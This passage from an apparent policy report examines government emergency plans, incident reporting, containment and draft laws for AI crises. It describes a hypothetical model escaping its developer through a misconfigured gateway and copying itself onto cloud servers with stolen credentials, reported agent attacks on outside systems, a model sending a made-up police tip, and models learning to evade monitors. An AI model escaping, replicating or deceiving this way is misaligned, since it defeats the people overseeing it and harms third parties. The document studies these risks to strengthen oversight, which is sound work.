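A disaster raises the chance of a law whether or not a state already has a draft bill, but by 12 percentage points more where it does. The draft may not explain all of that difference, because states with drafts probably also have more sympathetic legislators and stronger campaign groups, which would help a bill pass even if its sponsors had to write it from scratch. A convincing study would need some states to lack a draft for reasons unrelated to politics, such as the death of a bill's only sponsor shortly before the disaster.

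A less ambitious study could compare the wording of laws passed after shootings with the wording of earlier bills that failed. This would show how often legislators reuse old texts, but not whether they would have passed similar laws without those texts. Nobody seems to have counted this reuse systematically.

Averages from hurricanes and shootings may also poorly predict how legislators would respond to a rare and much larger event. Gagliarducci and colleagues note that the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 released almost twenty times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez and led to no significant environmental law. American parties had settled positions on guns and climate change during most of the years studied. Where their positions on AI are less settled, it is harder to predict whose agenda a crisis would serve.

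Measuring whether a draft improves the quality of a law is even harder, because researchers would first have to know whether the law worked. Luca and colleagues tried to use the timing of mass shootings to estimate how the resulting gun laws affected gun deaths, but there were too few shootings for a usable estimate. There is therefore no statistical estimate to replace the invented figures in the earlier calculation of a draft's value.

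## Government emergency plans for AI

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to work out what the US federal government would need in an AI emergency. It considers three scenarios: a system escapes its developer's control, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and people use a publicly released model to make biological weapons. For each, it examines how officials would find out and what they could then do. Later proposals address parts of these questions, and governments have adopted some of what they propose, mostly measures for companies to carry out.

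### One incident in five steps

Suppose an American developer is testing a model that can work for days with little supervision. One night the model reaches the internet through a badly configured network gateway and copies itself onto servers it rents from a cloud company using stolen credentials. So far it has hurt nobody. The table shows how the response would run if everyone followed the published proposals, using the legal powers available in late 2026.

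| Step | Who acts | Information they need | Authority in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer's security staff | Records of what the model did and where its traffic went | The developer's control of its own test; officials have no general right to look |
| Notification | The developer, then a government office | What happened, its effects and what the developer has done | State law in some cases, otherwise voluntary |
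| Escalation | Federal officials | What the model can do, where the copies are and whether they are spreading | The existing plan for cyber incidents, with no trigger specific to AI |
| Containment | The developer, cloud companies and federal officials | The location of every copy and what else runs on those machines | Ownership and contracts; the government's own powers are unclear |
| Recovery | The developer and outside investigators | Preserved logs and a copy of the model | Mostly voluntary |

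### Detection

The developer is best placed to notice the escape, because it can see what the model is doing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary advice to companies on such incidents, from the US agencies responsible for technical standards, electronic intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. The agencies want companies to monitor the model's reasoning and outputs, the software and computers that run it, and the network traffic, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. They also advise companies to deny the model any access to the logs and to plant "canaries", which raise an alarm when an agent strays outside its permitted area.

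Wasil and his co-authors did not want the government to depend on AI companies for warnings. They proposed regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, and inspectors based inside the companies, like those at American nuclear plants. They also proposed a hotline staffed by people who can recognise a serious AI warning. It would be an inexpensive way to help in situations like their scenario, where several employees are worried about a new system but don't know whom to call or whether anyone would believe them.

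Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe, a research institute, found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Knowing what to look for is also hard because a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A plan therefore needs a way for outsiders to report strange activity to developers. The October advice includes such a channel for affected third parties.

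### Notification

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring AI developers to notify a government agency as soon as they discover an incident, and within 24 hours at the latest. They would report by calling a 24-hour phone line or sending a short form to a constantly monitored inbox. By comparison, American nuclear plants must report events within 1 to 24 hours, depending on their severity.

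The staff on duty must first decide whether an event is an incident. Ortega proposes doing most of that work before a model is released. The developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened a claim would be an incident. Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not meaningfully help a non-specialist attack critical infrastructure, and then found someone using the model to attack an electricity substation. It would have to report this even if the attack did not interrupt the power supply. Ortega thinks this is easier to apply than the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm.

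A developer that made fewer claims would have fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests letting the agency review each case and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But it takes more judgement to decide whether an event has weakened a broad claim, and the method was meant to spare the night shift from making such judgements.

The scheme's more serious limitation is that it covers only publicly released models. The escaped model in the example was still being tested, and so were OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for models they use internally. After 2026, extending the scheme to those models looks like the first change to make.

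### Escalation

Once a government office has the report, someone must decide whether it describes an emergency. Somani and her co-authors found no clear threshold for this in AI companies' published safety policies.

The United States has a scale for cyber incidents. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes its six levels, which run from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant event, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. On its first night, the escaped model might rate only yellow, the level for an incident that could have wider consequences. Officials grade an incident by the consequences they expect, and in this case they would have very little basis for predicting them. A scale for AI would also have to reflect what the model is capable of and whether anyone can still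 stop it. The October advice recommends that companies set up their own severity scores but leaves a common system for future work.

Proposals differ over who in government should make the decisions. Wasil and his co-authors wanted a dedicated AI emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, alert the president's national security advisers and use triggers agreed in advance. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would give the lead on AI risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office within NIST that tests advanced models. A working group run jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council would co-ordinate the other agencies.

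CAISI has the technical knowledge, but it cannot give orders to the FBI or the Pentagon. The US Department of Health and Human Services had the same problem in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

### Containment

The developer can by itself follow the October advice to shut down the affected run automatically, pause similar agents, cancel any credentials the model has used and rebuild the computers it has tampered with. The cloud company can then close the rented account, which its contract probably allows because the customer used stolen credentials.

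If the cloud company refuses or is in another country, the government has to step in. Wasil and his co-authors listed three tasks for the first 48 hours: halt further development of the system, secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are enough to run it), and bring AI experts and security officials together. They did not name a law that would let officials order the halt. Some of the draft laws in the next section would give officials that power.

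Ortega compares how quickly governments have contained other emergencies. On 11 September 2001, American regulators closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Officials took about 36 hours to evacuate the town nearest to Chernobyl, and about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation around Three Mile Island. The aviation response was fastest partly because one agency could order every plane over the country to land, whereas no agency has similar authority over the world's data centres.

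Officials could also shut down too much. The incident-response framework from Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they can't see how far an AI incident has spread. Shutting down a data centre to contain an escaped model could also cut off a hospital that rents machines there. Better monitoring makes a narrower shutdown possible, but the logging it relies on has to be set up well before an incident.

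### Recovery

Before restarting the agents, the developer should rebuild from clean copies, repair the gateway and replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Under the October advice, companies should also keep the model's weights and logs as evidence, have people verify the main facts, and cross-check those facts with AI models from a different family, presumably because a model from the same family might share the escaped model's faults.

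If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. This item on the list has no equivalent in ordinary cybersecurity. Training strengthens whatever behaviour it rewards, so a developer that penalised only the escapes its monitors caught could end up with a model that is better at avoiding the monitors.

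At this stage, Ortega would give the government legal powers to demand documents and access to the model to find the cause, and to require every relevant developer, including those not involved, to fix the same weakness. American nuclear regulators have used similar powers. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, they began a research programme that led to new fire-safety rules in 1980. After Three Mile Island, they placed at least two inspectors at every plant. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for failures without punishing anyone, so that staff speak honestly. Such reviews conflict with Ortega's proposal, because staff may say less to an investigator whose findings could cost their employer a lot of money.

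### What governments had adopted by late 2026

| Place | Measure | State in late 2026 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | National Emergency Response Plan | Issued February 2025 | Government bodies |
| China | Guidelines on incidents in generative AI services | Issued September 2025; advisory | AI service providers |
| California | Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large AI developers |
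| New York | RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large AI developers |
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; a voluntary way to meet binding duties | Providers of the most capable models |
| United States | Practices for AI training and evaluation incidents | Published October 2026; voluntary | Developers and testers |
| United States | National Cyber Incident Response Plan | 2016 version, with a draft update from December 2024 | Federal agencies |
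| Australia | National AI Plan | Released December 2025; sends AI incidents through existing crisis arrangements | Federal government |

### China's plan and its severity levels

China has the most developed written plans for AI emergencies. President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI at a Politburo session in April 2025, two months after the national emergency plan first listed AI security. The guidelines that followed sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Chinese law also uses four levels for natural disasters and industrial accidents. The guidelines apply the four phases of Chinese emergency law to AI: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

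The national plan only lists AI among other dangers, and the guidelines cover how companies should handle incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Neither is a plan for a runaway model. Zhang and his co-authors, most of them at Chinese universities, judge that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that its preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safety measures for each level of danger.

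Chinese regulators showed in early 2026 that they could move fast. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The state could act easily because it was largely giving orders to its own organisations. A private developer's escaped model would be harder to deal with, though the Chinese government has more power over private companies than most governments do.

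### Reporting duties

The Californian, New York and European rules require companies to report incidents, so companies have to set up reporting channels before they need them. Someone must be on call who knows what counts as an incident and where to send the report, and this preparation may be more useful than any single report.

Signing the European code is voluntary, but the most capable models fall under binding duties in the EU's AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets them. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report early. The American laws rely more on penalties, but the maximum penalties are small for companies of this size, at $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat offences in New York.

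California's 24-hour deadline would probably not apply to the escaped model, which has put nobody's life at risk yet. Its developer might have the 15 days the law allows for other serious incidents, or might decide the law does not cover the event.

Legal deadlines also do nothing about incidents that nobody has discovered. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes long delays in 2026. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to detect it. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened. The columnist has a commercial interest in selling security services, but the figure for the Philadelphia tip comes from Anthropic. When delays are this long, it hardly matters whether the deadline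 is 24 hours or 72.

A formal report also goes only to the government, although other developers are the companies most likely to have the same weakness. At a workshop in May 2026, the slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treated continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments as separate from formal reporting, and a plan needs both. Even then, "reporting is not response", as The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, puts it. In August 2026 it complained that no federal plan covered what happens after an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

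### American federal steps

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to add AI to the country's existing methods for responding to computer incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that instruction to the May workshop in *AI Incident Management*. NIST, NSA and CISA issued the voluntary AI incident response practices in October 2026, almost 15 months after the plan. The practices use the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order requires agencies to use it for AI (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). CAISI was renamed CAISSI for the same reason.

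The agencies tell companies to expect their agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. They also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricked the agent into this or built a hidden flaw into the model, the agencies count the action as instructed and treat it as a different kind of problem.

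The distinction between an agent hijacked by attackers and one acting on its own makes sense in a final report but is hard to apply when an incident begins, because the two may look identical until investigators have read the logs. A company should start the same response in either case and classify the incident later.

The columnist at TechRadar objects instead that the advice addresses the laboratories and ignores their victims. By his count, four developers disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of those actions reached an outside party. A hospital or government department that finds someone else's agent in its network will get little help from a document about how to run tests.

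The October practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review's contributor expects courts and insurers to treat them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a company that ignored them could have to justify that in court. That would give companies a reason to prepare, but it would not guide federal officials. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to revise its main guide to computer incidents. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

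A year earlier, CNAS had asked agencies to write contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, practise them with companies, and review each incident afterwards. It also wanted a plan for making information-sharing and safety tests compulsory if companies stopped co-operating voluntarily. CNAS argued that this would protect innovation, because a government with a practised response is less likely to panic after a setback and damage the whole industry.

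### The proposal for an Australian plan

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the charity Good Ancestors, explain why existing arrangements may not be enough in *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026). Australia organises its crisis plans by type of hazard, and the closest one to AI is a cyber incident, defined as harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that guides someone through making a biological weapon harms none of these. If officials treated this as a cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister would lead the response, and the people involved would mostly be experts in network break-ins.

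One proposal is to give AI its own category and plan in government emergency planning. Officials would meet AI developers and data-centre operators before a crisis and agree on who could authorise each measure, such as restricting access to a model or withdrawing an AI service. They would also identify what else would stop working if each measure were taken.

The breach that OpenAI reported after 84 days supports only part of this argument. The TechRadar column lists the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, among the systems that AI agents reached. An intrusion into a government website fits the cyber category. Australia lacked prompt notice from a foreign company, so the relationships that Grundy and Sadler recommend may be more urgent than the new category.

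### General capacity or detailed plans

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would put less effort into deciding the response in advance. Their paper *Radical Optionality* starts from the familiar dilemma that governments may write the wrong rules if they act early but may be too late to prevent damage if they wait. They propose that governments build the ability to regulate AI well but hold off on most regulation. They would start with reporting rules, whistleblower protections, government testing of new models, better security for model weights, and legal definitions that regulators can update without a new law.

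Their case depends on the claim that this capacity takes years to build. If a government could hire the experts and set up the tests within a month of seeing the danger, it could wait. They also assume that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, so they want to avoid heavy rules in the meantime.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes what happened when the US government had too little of this capacity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that companies with early access warned of danger to critical infrastructure. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for checking new models. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that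 officials who cannot assess a model or strengthen society's defences can only crack down or accept whatever the model does.

They consider Mythos an easy case. Companies such as Mozilla used private access to find and repair flaws in their own software, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Vaccines, protective equipment and systems for spotting new pathogens take far longer. They also worry that, because of the ban, an executive who discovers that the next model could help make a biological weapon may hesitate to tell the government, which no law requires them to do.

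The argument for capacity has weaknesses. Winter and Bullock say their measures would cost companies almost nothing, but their options include compulsory testing. They also argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything that slightly improves the outcome is worth doing. Someone who thought strict licensing would help could defend it with the same argument, so the argument doesn't show that capacity is better than rules. Flexible legal powers are also risky, as the history of section 215 of the PATRIOT Act shows.

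Even governments with ample capacity also need to decide who is in charge. In 2020 the United States had some of the world's best epidemiologists and still changed the leadership of its COVID-19 response twice in a month. A detailed plan will get some of the crisis wrong, but writing one forces officials to find out which powers, people and phone numbers they lack. Governments might sensibly start with a short plan for one or two scenarios, then work out what it would take to carry it out and spend money on whatever is missing.

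### Whether containment would work

All of these plans assume that people can still stop the AI system when they try. Somani and her co-authors doubt that this would be true in the worst cases. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Delay makes an escaped model much harder to contain. Suppose, for illustration, that the model can double its number of copies every six hours. If the developer notices the escape at once, there will be 16 copies when Ortega's 24-hour limit for notifying the government runs out, and 256 at the end of the 48 hours that Wasil and his co-authors allowed for the first emergency measures. Switching off one rented account takes a phone call, but finding 256 copies at several cloud companies in several countries would take an international operation, and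 a single missed copy could start the spread again.

Real copies could not multiply so freely, because a powerful model needs a lot of expensive hardware and relatively few companies rent it out. Zhang and his co-authors therefore want those companies to watch for AI systems replicating themselves. This monitoring is probably the most promising way to stop an escaped model, but it becomes less effective as capable models get small enough to run on ordinary machines.

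Speed is a problem even without copying. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, which is a reason to use automatic cut-offs. But these will sometimes shut down systems that are working properly, and operators tend to switch off alarms after too many false ones.

Wasil and his co-authors point out that nobody can recall model weights once a foreign state has stolen them, and the same is true of a model released for anyone to download. For these cases they focus mainly on prevention. Even in their loss-of-control scenario, the emergency measures begin while the company still holds the system, at the first signs that AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. They offer no method for regaining control of a system that has become more capable than the people trying to recapture it.

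Because containment may not work, governments have reason to spend more on security and detection, where a little money goes further, and to plan for containment failing. Britain's influenza bill assumed that the threat would spread whatever the government did, an assumption that suits planning for failed containment of AI better than it suited COVID-19. An AI plan could include a chapter that makes the same assumption and sets out how hospitals, banks and power companies would keep working for weeks with their networks disconnected.

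## Draft AI laws and treaties written for use after a crisis

An American official trying to stop an escaped AI model in late 2026 would have had to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A few organisations have drafted laws that would grant the missing powers, or have at least described what those laws should contain. Any such law has to specify what triggers the powers, who decides to use them, what that person may order, how long an order lasts and who can overturn it.

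### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American group that advised Congress on catastrophic risks from AI, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of the bill would set up a permanent licensing system. A new federal agency would issue separate permits for the hardware behind a high-risk AI model, for training it, for keeping its weights and for releasing it.

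The emergency powers have a section of their own. According to thezvi's *RTFB*, a blogger's clause-by-clause commentary, the president could declare an emergency because of an AI-related risk to national security. The declaration could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. In the meantime officials could:

- suspend permits and stop particular work on frontier AI
- require extra safety precautions
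- seize model weights
- limit access to hardware
- impose a general moratorium
- take any other action, consistent with the Act, that the agency's head thinks necessary against an imminent major risk

The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) quotes clauses that appear to come from the same list. They would also let officials encrypt the weights or bar named people from going near an AI system. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to do what they could to comply would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

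The agency's head could act before the president did, but people disagree about how long this power would last. Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, claims in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the head could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months. Jason Green-Lowe replies in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Green-Lowe ran CAIP, so he presumably knew what the clause was meant to do. But if an experienced policy analyst misread it, a company's lawyers might misread it too when an order arrived.

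Chilson calls the powers dictatorial. *RTFB* also expresses unease about them but identifies no alternative. If a president decides that an AI project is an imminent threat to the country, waiting for Congress to pass a law is hardly a workable response. One reader wondered whether the government would fire missiles at a data centre and argue about the legality afterwards. This is the best argument for writing the powers down, because a law can set limits that a president who is improvising might not accept.

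American courts might block some of the orders. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it occurs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could more easily defend an order to seize weights than an order to stop researchers from sharing their methods. The paper also classes limits on releasing open models, or on outside access to a model, as prior restraint. A court might still uphold such limits in a real emergency, but a company could ask a judge to suspend them during the first few days, when they matter most.

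CAIP published its bill years before anyone might need it, so critics had time to find faults. One clause would have let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had struck down if it changed a single important threshold or consequence by 20%, for example by lowering a limit from 100 units to 80. Even a commentator sympathetic to the bill wanted that clause removed. British officials missed out on this kind of criticism in early 2020, when they kept their coronavirus clauses secret from the people who would have to apply them.

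The bill had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson wrote. The Center for AI Policy issued a new version in April 2025. *Model Legislation* (2025) would now make permits depend on independent private audits, but it keeps the emergency powers.

### A British power to direct companies

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied on fragile voluntary commitments from companies. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a briefing by Nathan Gevao published by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the think tank's recommendations for the AI bill then expected from the government. The think tank recommended that the bill require AI companies to report serious incidents and let the government obtain information from them, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models.

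The order of these powers makes sense because a demand for information does little damage if the alarm is false, while cutting off a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and banks. Everyone also lacked information in the first days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. If officials had had the power to demand records, they could have asked every frontier developer to check its logs on the first day.

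Gevao's summary lists no trigger, time limit or right of appeal, and Parliament would argue about all of them. The debate over the coronavirus bill in 2020 was mainly about its expiry date. Most frontier developers are American, which would also limit British ministers' power however the law was drafted. Ministers could tell a company to stop serving customers in Britain, but they could not easily make it switch off a model running in Virginia.

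The proposal also depended on a bill that did not exist. As of September 2025, the government had not announced what the bill would contain or when it would consult on it. By March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues were writing that the government had promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

### The "off-the-shelf" treaty

A national order has no force abroad, where copies of an escaped model may be running. Chatham House therefore wants governments to prepare an international agreement that they can adopt quickly after a crisis. It explains how to write the agreement but doesn't provide a draft.

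Negotiators would first agree on what the treaty covers, its main obligations, its technical and political language, and, in general terms, how members would enforce it. The rest would come in modules that governments could choose according to the industry, institutions and type of damage involved. A crisis that began in banking might need different modules from one caused by an AI-designed pathogen. Members could amend the treaty later. They would use existing bodies to monitor and enforce it where possible, because a new agency would take years to build.

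Governments would also agree in advance on "red lines", meaning levels or types of AI risk that they consider unacceptable. Crossing a line would trigger a specific procedure. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for instance, countries might have to share reports of the threat. Some of these procedures would not need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulators, already has arrangements for crises and could extend them to market shocks caused by AI.

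The most useful idea is to draft a treaty before asking governments to commit to it. Diplomats from rival countries could work on the text even while their governments were unwilling to sign, and leave disputes about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until the countries were ready to bring it into force.

A draft treaty that postponed inspections would leave out the clause that keeps the United States and China from agreeing, and the hardest part of the negotiation would have to happen during the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. The advice to rely on existing enforcement bodies has a similar weakness, because the same paper finds that most international institutions lack the power to constrain governments or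 AI companies.

### What the Kigali Amendment shows

Chatham House's example of a ready text is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers had adopted these gases for refrigerators and air conditioners because they do not harm the ozone layer, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the existing ozone treaty, and they kept reintroducing it until the other members agreed.

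The early draft helped by giving governments a definite text to argue over for seven years, and by the end they disagreed mostly about dates and money. The American and Chinese presidents announced in 2013 that they would work together on HFCs, companies developed substitutes, and developing countries won later deadlines and financial help. These developments, rather than a disaster, led governments to agree. The draft's sponsors also pressed for it every year, so it was closer to a stalled bill than to a plan held for an emergency.

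The Kigali Amendment better supports Chatham House's advice about existing institutions. The Montreal Protocol already had regular meetings, trade restrictions on countries outside it and a fund for poorer members, so negotiators could add a group of chemicals to a working system. AI has no comparable treaty to amend.

The nuclear agreements of 1986 fit the argument about crises much better. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. By late September, governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident that might affect their neighbours and one on helping each other afterwards. The drafters could start from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had recently published on both subjects. The Soviet Union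 was also an IAEA member, and the agency had staff who understood both reactors and treaties.

But these conventions only committed governments to warn and assist one another, and did not give inspectors power over anyone's reactors. The Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, produced only a non-binding action plan. After an AI crisis, governments might likewise agree quickly to notify each other, and a draft of that agreement would be very useful. These precedents give much less reason to expect a treaty that limits what countries may build.

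### A draft agreement to halt AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, aims to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide," according to Reason. In 2025 its governance team published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a certain size and restrict research that could make the ban ineffective. Members would track AI chips and check how others were using them. The limit would be 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. The ban would last until members believed that development could safely resume. CAIP's bill uses the same figure, but only as the point at which a developer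 would have to start testing its model every month.

This draft's restrictions depend on the size of a training run, so applying them would not require deciding whether an incident is serious enough or establishing what caused it. A crisis would matter only as the reason for governments to sign. But they would have to be frightened enough to give up most of the industry's progress for an unknown period, and each would have to believe that the other could not cheat.

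Signing the treaty would not be enough in the United States either. Congress would need to pass laws to carry out the treaty's limits on research, and those laws would have to survive in court. Mark and Scher (Scher works at MIRI) describe government classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint.

### Promises made before a crisis

Companies and governments could also prepare by telling each other what they will do. Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies have written triggers for their own decisions, such as strengthening security when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. But cloud providers and power companies can seldom learn from these policies what to expect. The policies may also lack a response to awkward cases, such as a model that copies itself out of the laboratory but then fails to improve itself.

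Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The body running the register would then look for gaps and conflicts.

Suppose a cloud company promises to close an escaped model's accounts as soon as the developer confirms the escape in writing, but the developer plans only to telephone the government. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but a reviewer who read both would see that nobody had promised to send the written confirmation.

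The case for such a register rests partly on experiments about climate change, in which players could avoid a shared loss if together they contributed enough money. When they did not know how much would be enough, co-operation collapsed, even among people who wanted it and understood the stakes. Mengesha argues that AI companies are in a similar position, because they disagree about where the danger begins and cannot see how others would respond. Publishing the plans would remove the uncertainty about how others would respond, but not about where the danger begins.

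Because companies might not keep their promises, the proposal includes rewards and penalties. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or become eligible for government contracts. It might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it did nothing. But a company that writes its own trigger can choose one that will hardly ever be met, so reviewers would have to mark such plans down severely.

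Companies have other reasons to avoid clear triggers. A vague policy leaves managers free to respond to competitors and gives them something to bargain with in negotiations with regulators. Some conditional promises also weaken safety. Mengesha points out that Anthropic had proposed allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another company passed the same danger threshold without them. That promise, though clear and public, would make both companies less careful.

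### Triggers that are too narrow or too broad

Every draft law triggered by an incident has to define that incident, and legislators usually write the definition with the last crisis in mind. *Deep Dive Episode 214*, a Regulatory Transparency Project discussion of American emergency laws, cites Florida, whose statutes focused on hurricanes and riots. In some states, it was unclear at first whether a pandemic counted as an emergency.

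The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 appears to have the same fault. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack in support, but the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, so it would apparently not have covered that attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

To avoid excluding a real crisis, drafters usually define an emergency broadly, which makes the law easier to misuse. The Cato Institute warned in October 2026 that many state laws let a governor declare an emergency over any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The governor may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote these powers for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but a governor could use them against an AI company. Public fear alone might seem to justify doing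 so. The institute cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it at least moderately likely.

Suppose officials examine 20 alarming incidents over ten years, and two are real emergencies. With a narrow trigger, they can act in only one of the two but never act by mistake. A broad trigger lets them act in both, but they also issue six needless orders. The broad trigger is better if responding to the second emergency prevents more harm than the six needless orders cause.

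That harm depends heavily on how long an order lasts. If each needless order runs for a year, the broad trigger causes six years of unnecessary restrictions, compared with 84 days if each lapses after 14 days. A government can therefore accept a much broader trigger if its orders are short. These totals leave out damage that a quick expiry cannot undo, such as destroyed hardware or an official's use of the power to punish a company he dislikes.

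The effects of false alarms also build up. Mengesha notes that they damage the credibility of the whole system and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm accumulate unnoticed. After six needless orders, officials might hesitate over a seventh that was needed.

A law can set different triggers for different powers. Wilkinson and colleagues would let officials demand data on the low bar of "reasonable grounds". A law could require stronger evidence before officials isolated particular machines, and a vote of the legislature before they halted an entire industry. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's list of powers would fit this arrangement well. CAIP's bill makes nearly all its powers depend on a single declaration, so a president who needed only to suspend one permit would also gain the authority to stop the whole industry.

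### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute wants states to set limits on AI emergency powers before anyone is tempted to abuse those powers. To declare an emergency, a governor would need an objective finding, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. A rise in public anxiety or a company's internal warning that no outsider had checked would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. If approved, it would last for a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which emergency tools applied to AI and leave out the most sweeping ones.

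The institute's main evidence is how states changed their emergency powers after COVID-19. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Because these changes came after governors had used the powers, people ended up arguing about the governors rather than the rules.

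Many states still have weak controls on emergency powers. The R Street Institute, another think tank that favours limited government, found in 2021 that a legislature usually couldn't cancel one emergency order without ending the whole emergency and every other order with it. An AI law could let legislators revoke orders individually, so that they could end a moratorium, for example, but keep an order isolating an escaped model.

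It also matters who has to act for an emergency to continue. Under the National Emergencies Act, a federal law from the 1970s, declarations expire after a year unless the president renews them. This has been a very weak limit. The Cato Institute counted 40 national emergencies in force by 2022, including one that began with the Iranian hostage crisis four decades earlier. CAIP's bill is stricter, because the emergency would end after a year unless Congress acted.

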